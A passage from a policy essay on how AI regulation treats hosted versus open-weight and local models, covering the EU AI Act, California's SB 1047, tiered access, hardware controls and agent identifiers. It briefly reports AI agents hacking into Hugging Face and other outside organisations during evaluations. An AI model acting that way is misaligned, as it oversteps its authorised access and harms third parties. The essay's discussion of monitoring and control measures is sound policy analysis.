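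The system depends on the employer admitting that it uses the tool. Article 26 requires employers to inform applicants, but a recruiter could paste CVs into a chatbot or run Qwen on a laptop without telling them. Under Article 25(1), an employer that turns a general tool into a high-risk one also takes on the provider's duties, but an authority cannot enforce those duties if it does not know about the use. If the recruiter used a chatbot, its host might at least have a record of the requests.

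### Two rules that fit local software badly

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it to agree in writing what information and help the supplier will give. The July amendments added fines for breaking this rule, which exempts suppliers of open-source tools but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The Dutch company may have downloaded Qwen without any contact with Alibaba, which has little reason to promise help to a non-paying user. Qwen's licence might count as the agreement, but open-source licences usually disclaim responsibility and offer no support. The company could instead get the model from a commercial supplier willing to sign, but it would lose some of the independence that made the download attractive.

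The rule on older systems could favour local software. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market before the new duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The amending regulation explains that one unit sold before the deadline is enough to protect later units of the same type and model. A local program that stays the same could remain exempt for years. The developer of a hosted service updates it more often and is more likely to make a change that ends the exemption. (If public authorities are the intended users, the system must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

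### What recall means for copied weights

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 93* page uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

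For a hosted model, all three measures are practical, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. The Commission could also ask a company to block only users in the EU, which doesn't require knowing anyone's nationality. Some people would get around the block by disguising their location.

If the weights had been published, the developer could stop official downloads, ask hosts and download sites to remove the model, and publish a corrected version, but it couldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

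The Act doesn't specify whether such an effort would count as a recall. Article 3 defines the recall of an AI system as a measure that aims to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. The word "aims" suggests that a serious attempt might be enough. But this definition covers systems, and the Act doesn't define recall for general-purpose models. Article 93 also applies only to providers. A company such as Fireworks that merely hosts somebody else's model is not obviously its provider, so the Commission might have to rely on the developer to ask the host to remove it.

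### Adjusting duties to the way a model is released

Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Those that don't follow it must show compliance by other means. The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Its core measures are the same for open and closed weights, but the chapter allows for differences in how developers release their models.

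Under the Code, safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and developers must take into account how they will distribute the model. This should be much harder to achieve with open weights, since a host can block fine-tuning on its own servers. The Code also calls for developers to protect weights from theft, but only until they publish them. After release, a host can monitor a model through its own logs, while an open-weight developer can collect users' reports and look for signs of misuse in malware, code repositories and public forums. These methods are reasonable substitutes for logs, but they would miss criminals who are careful to avoid leaving such signs.

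The July amendments took a similar approach to the ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or of children. Article 5(1a) covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produce such images without significant technical modification. The article lists "architecture" among the features that can make such images foreseeable, but the word seems to mean technical design, not whose machines run the system.

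Where the system runs affects the safeguards. Recital 12 suggests that providers who keep control of a system, for instance by offering it through a website, could track and report misuse. When someone bypasses the safeguards, the provider must respond in a way that is reasonable given its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". xAI could therefore have to change Grok on its servers, while the developer of an open-weight image model might only have to improve its next release.

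The ban on using such systems applies only to deployers. Someone who makes these images at home for purely personal purposes is not a deployer under the Act, so stopping them is a matter for criminal law.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models.

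The first known dispute concerns models running on their developers' own machines. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Although OpenAI was well placed to observe its agents, the regulator saw only what OpenAI chose to publish.

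On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

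It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about its reach. Most of the Act's duties for models start when a company places a model on the market, but OpenAI found that an internal research model had the largest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models that a company never releases.

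The Commission's 2024 guidance offers some support, since it also counts a model as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The guidance makes an exception for purely internal processes, but this does not cover models with systemic risk. OpenAI could reply that a model still being tested is not yet in service. The Act may therefore be least certain to apply to models that have never left their developer's servers, although these are the easiest to switch off.

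### Equal harms and impossible duties

The case for a law that ignores where a system runs is that equal harms deserve equal duties. A biased hiring program does an applicant the same harm whether it runs in the cloud or on the employer's own computer. If the law imposed lighter duties on local software, companies could move their hiring tools onto their own machines to avoid the rules. Officials would also have to classify hybrid products that split their work between a phone and the cloud, and rewrite the law whenever a model that once needed a server could run on a laptop.

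Some duties can't be imposed equally because some developers would be unable to perform them. No developer can recall every copy of the weights it has published, and fining one for failing to do so would in effect ban publication. Phrases such as "under their control" avoid this result by limiting a company's duties to what it can do. With the hiring tool, little protection is lost, because the supermarket has to keep the logs that the software company can't. With an open-weight model, often nobody takes over the developer's duties, because a home user is not a deployer and someone who strips out the safeguards is rarely a provider. A developer that keeps less control therefore has less to do after release, even though the public then has less protection.

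A law that doesn't distinguish between hosted and downloadable models can still impose strict duties before release. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce that risk, however they distribute the model. Developers can count filters and account bans towards this duty if they host the model, but not if they publish its weights. If GLM-5.3 falls under this article, Z.ai would have to show that the risk was acceptable without such controls, remove the dangerous ability, or keep the weights private. The same standard would then lead to different measures for hosted and downloadable models, but only if the Commission decided that some models are too dangerous to publish and its small evaluation unit identified them before the weights were online.

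## Proposals for rules that follow deployment, and the objections

Some researchers propose laws that require different safety measures for hosted and downloadable models, and others propose allowing the most capable models only as hosted services. Critics of almost every such proposal object that people will move to whichever arrangement the law regulates least.

### Three ways to write the law

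A legislature that wants to limit the harm from models that are good at hacking could give every supplier the same duties, such as keeping records of use and stopping the model when a regulator asks. China's rules come close to this. Sokhansanj found that their core duties, which include screening content and labelling AI output, differ little between open and closed models.

Alternatively, the law could set the same safety goal for everyone and let them meet it in different ways. If the goal were to keep the expected harm over a model's lifetime below a fixed limit, a host could meet it by monitoring use and cutting off attackers. A developer that wanted to publish the weights would have to pass stricter tests beforehand, because it could not correct a mistake later.

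The legislature could also decide which architectures may serve which purposes. Toh and Jain (2026) propose offering the most capable models only through hosted services or similar supervised arrangements in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Such limits can also favour local systems, for example if a law required courts to process sealed evidence on their own machines.

| Design | Duty on a host | Duty on a developer that publishes weights | Main weakness |
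|---|---|---|---|
| Same duties | Keep records; stop the model on request | The same | The developer can't perform them after release |
| Same goal, different means | Monitor use and stop attacks | Pass stricter tests before release | Officials must judge whether very different protections are equally good |
| Limits on architecture | Vet customers for the most capable models | Keep those models unpublished | A badly set threshold blocks useful models or lets dangerous ones through |

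Letting the means vary makes sense only if hosts' monitoring is good enough to justify lighter tests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing a model while it runs, such as filtering its output or suspending customers. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. Thirteen of the twenty were adequate against a misuser with few resources, but only three against a very well-resourced one, and none could constrain a state that ran the servers itself. Models on consumer machines had no shared monitoring. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement (a second person checked seven and agreed on five), but the pattern is plausible. Monitoring deters amateurs and depends on an honest host, so a regulator that accepts it in place of stricter testing should check that it works.

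### California's shutdown duty

California nearly enacted a law with some of these features. In August 2024 its legislature approved SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". An early draft defined this so broadly that open-weight developers feared they would have to stop copies on other people's computers. The final version limited the shutdown requirement to training and to the models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

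A developer could therefore reduce its shutdown duty by publishing the weights. But the bill required developers to take reasonable care before release to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage. This duty extended to modified versions. A developer that could not shut a model down would presumably have had to do more beforehand to show reasonable care. Developers were also to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

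Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. SB 53, a narrower law he signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not include a shutdown requirement.

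### Releasing models by degrees

Özcan and colleagues propose making a model's openness depend on evidence of its safety. Most models would stay free to download. A model that crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science would be released only to researchers whose credentials had been checked, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can run the model but don't receive its weights. Government safety institutes would develop the thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as biology.

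Setting those thresholds will be difficult. Özcan and colleagues compare reports on biological misuse by the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both organisations concluded that AI could not yet create a biological weapon without considerable human expertise. RAND, which studied general language models, was much more alarmed than the National Academies, which concentrated on specialised design tools. A regulator could have used the two reports to justify different thresholds.

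Verified downloads also fail completely if one recipient leaks the file. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week the weights were circulating publicly. A sandbox avoids this problem, but it is a hosted service, so researchers still depend on whoever runs it.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access, for learning, exploration and frontier work. An independent body would judge each system on its capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record. It would place the system in the highest tier that any one of these criteria indicates, so a developer could not get an autonomous hacking agent into the lowest tier by calling it educational. Systems in the top tier would have no public weights.

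The plan might keep far more models from open release than its description suggests. A system whose safeguards don't survive fine-tuning would get the narrowest access its tier allows, or move up a tier until its developer produced better evidence. Since ordinary safety training rarely survives fine-tuning, a strict regulator could move most capable open-weight models into the hosted-only tier. Toh and Jain also describe that tier as "at or near the frontier", which shifts as models improve. They want tests of dangerous abilities to count most at this boundary, which would avoid the problem if the pass mark stayed fixed.

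### Help for people who run their own models

Sokhansanj accepts that people will run models privately and proposes ways to make this safer. One is an "ethical runtime environment", optional software that wraps a model and enforces limits the user has chosen. A therapist could block replies that might harm vulnerable patients, and a researcher could switch on an audit log. The software would also check whether someone else had tampered with the model. Sokhansanj also proposes that open-source communities agree on ways to label AI-made content and watch public code repositories for dangerous projects.

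These tools would mostly help people who already want to be careful. Someone making abuse images would turn the software off. Sokhansanj's proposal for legal "safe harbours" could influence more people, because it would protect developers and users from certain lawsuits if they took specified precautions. Ohio already protects companies this way when they suffer a data breach despite reasonable security.

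A safe harbour gives an incentive only to those who might otherwise be liable. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive makes commercial suppliers of defective software liable even if they were not at fault, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. So a company that sells a phone with a faulty model could face a claim, while a hobbyist who posts a model without safeguards probably could not.

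Local systems can also keep useful records. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) describes an offline assistant designed to log which sources it used, how confident it was and whether it answered or declined. Its tests ran on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. A business could show such logs to an inspector as evidence of record-keeping under the EU's AI Act without sending anything to the software's maker, although an owner who wanted to conceal something could still delete them.

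### Rules inside the chip

If governments can't control copied weights, they could try to control the machines that run them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, favours this over restricting open models, because restrictions may push users out of regulators' sight. The proposal draws on Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), a design that puts a second processor beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof case to check that the chip's work follows agreed rules. The second processor could, for example, prove without revealing the model that a company had stayed below a training limit.

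Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

- Large training runs would produce a signed record of the computing power and chips they used.
- The most capable models would run only on approved installations that nobody could clone.
- Chips would report their compliance at regular intervals, and those that missed a report would lose some of their abilities instead of shutting down at once.

A chip on a sealed network could check its own licence offline, and staff could renew the licence by physical delivery.

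The training record is the most practical of these rules, because training a leading model takes thousands of recent chips. The rule against cloning conflicts with open publication, because anyone could run ordinary published weights on an older chip that makes no checks. To prevent this, the developer would have to encrypt the weights so that only approved machines could run them, and the model would no longer be open in the usual sense.

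Older chips will work for years, and smugglers can supply newer ones. Gomes cites a network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, but replies that door locks are useful even though they don't stop every burglar. That is a good defence of controls on training but a much weaker one of controls on misuse, since a laptop is enough to run an existing small model.

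Governments could also abuse the controls, for example by remotely slowing down the chips of a disfavoured company or a dissident. Even American allies might refuse to buy chips with a foreign off-switch. Gomes would require approval from several independent parties for any restriction, a public log of every restriction, and rules that expire unless renewed. These protections are sensible, but they would require the United States to share a power it now exercises alone, and foreign buyers who saw Fable 5 go offline because of one letter would have reason to doubt that it would agree to this.

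### Checking agents where they act

AI agents make purchases, send messages and use other companies' services, so those companies can sometimes check an agent even if nobody can see the computer running it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed agent identifiers, live monitoring and logs. A host can add all three to the agents it runs. For agents that people run themselves, the paper suggested that banks and other service providers could refuse any that lack a trusted identifier.

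Suppose an agent on someone's laptop tries to open forty bank accounts to launder money. The bank could reject it for having no identifier, or freeze the accounts after seeing the same identifier forty times. The agent might try to avoid this by giving each application to a separate sub-agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that identifiers could link sub-agents to the agent that created them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish even identical copies of an agent, and logs of every handover between agents, so that investigators can find where something went wrong.

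*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) offers a way to trace an agent that nobody registered in advance. An authorised investigator gets a "canary", a distinctive piece of content, into the agent's interactions, and the AI company then matches it to a session and account in its logs. The method is for models that an AI company hosts, so it can't trace a local agent. It would also fail with a private cloud that doesn't store requests.

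It is also unclear who should issue identifiers to agents that people run themselves. *Visibility into AI Agents* points to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites security certificates free and automatically. An identifier that easy to get would reveal little about the person behind an agent, whereas one tied to a passport would let companies track that person everywhere the agent went. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for a national identity system in China, tries to balance accountability with privacy, which it argues operators have legitimate reasons to want. People can also steal identifiers, and an agent can pass as a person by clicking through an ordinary website.

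Governments have started work on some of this. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), NIST launched a programme on agent standards, including identity, in February 2026, and Singapore issued guidance in January under which organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The great advantage of such checks is that they apply to both hosted and local agents. However, they do nothing about harm that involves no outside service, such as making a fake sexual image at home.

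### If misusers move elsewhere

How much a rule for hosted models prevents depends on what people do after losing access. The figures in this example are invented. Criminals use a new model for fraud, causing 10 incidents a day. If a host notices and stops them after 21 days, there are 210 incidents. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can stop the model, but misuse halves every 180 days as criminals switch to newer tools and victims improve their defences. Adding up the shrinking daily numbers gives:

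10 × 180 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 2,600 incidents

Here ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. Stopping the hosted model seems to prevent the difference, about 2,390 incidents. But if half of its misusers would move to an existing open model that served them equally well, stopping it would prevent only about 1,200, and if nine in ten would move, about 240. The share who move matters far more here than the host's speed, since stopping the model ten days sooner would prevent at most 100 more incidents.

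Nobody has measured that share for real criminals. Gomes offers some evidence that restrictions push people elsewhere, including a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. That shows workers ignoring their employers' bans, but public tools are usually hosted, so it is weak evidence that people move to private computers. Chip smuggling is better evidence of evasion, though it involves buyers with a lot of money.

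Legitimate customers can move from hosted models to ones they run themselves. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on sealed classified networks, with no usage policy to negotiate. Any agency that dislikes a hosted model's restrictions can switch if the weaker open-weight model is good enough for the job.

Strict rules on publication could push developers in the opposite direction. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that penalising open weights would favour closed systems in the United States and let other countries lead in open ones. This is a serious objection to testing every open-weight model, but it is weaker if the strict tests apply only to models with dangerous abilities that no downloadable model yet has. Displacement should also be lowest for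 those models, because misusers would have no equally good alternative.

### Products that change category

An update to a hybrid product can move work from a company's servers to the user's phone overnight. If only hosted services had to keep records, the company could use such an update to avoid that duty. Different laws already apply to the hosted and on-device parts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) predicts that cloud agents will mostly trigger the EU's rules on personal data and online platforms, while agents on devices will increasingly trigger the Cyber Resilience Act and the Data Act.

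Lawmakers could avoid classifying the whole product by attaching duties to the parts each company controls. A phone maker, for example, would be responsible for its servers, the updates it sends and the model it ships. The Cyber Resilience Act is a useful precedent because it defines a product to include the remote data processing that comes with it. If an update moved a dangerous ability from the server to the phone, the law could treat the update as a new release and require the stricter tests before release, so that companies couldn't easily avoid the rules by moving the work.

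### Power and private data

Rules that favour hosting would strengthen companies that are already very powerful. Three providers account for about 88% of American enterprises' use of AI through APIs in working products, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, which develops open models, but the concern doesn't depend on the exact figure. A few companies could raise prices, refuse service or hand over customers' data.

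The danger is greater where governments persecute their critics. Activists have good reason not to discuss plans with a service whose records the police can demand, though the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* exaggerates in describing open-weight models as the one thing that lets them fight authoritarianism. *Visibility into AI Agents* recognises that extending surveillance to rented computers would not necessarily be safer, because monitoring the customers of a few dominant cloud companies would amount to monitoring much of society.

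Supporters of hosting can reduce these drawbacks by making only a few models hosted-only, letting several competing hosts run each one, and requiring a court's approval before officials read anyone's requests. Private clouds would protect the data even better, but less misuse would be detected. Each additional host, however, is another place from which someone could steal the weights. Whatever the safeguards, users of a hosted-only model still need somebody's permission to keep using it. This objection therefore applies most strongly to limits on architecture, because stricter tests before publication still let anyone run the models that pass.

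### Publishers in other countries

The best open-weight models come from China, so an American rule on publishing weights may not affect them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* adds that thousands of variants without safeguards already circulate freely.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the United States make safer open-weight models a national priority. Businesses would benefit from a capable model that resisted hijacking and came from a developer they trusted, but criminals would keep using whichever model helped them most. Fedasiuk's safety thresholds for American clouds would have much the same limit.

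Only cooperation between governments could keep a dangerous foreign model from being published. Özcan and colleagues want national safety institutes to align their tests, so that a developer can't escape scrutiny by releasing a model from another country. But the institutes have different priorities, and shared tests alone would not give anyone the power to block a release. Until China adopts and uses such a power, a strict American rule would matter mainly for American models that overtook the foreign ones.
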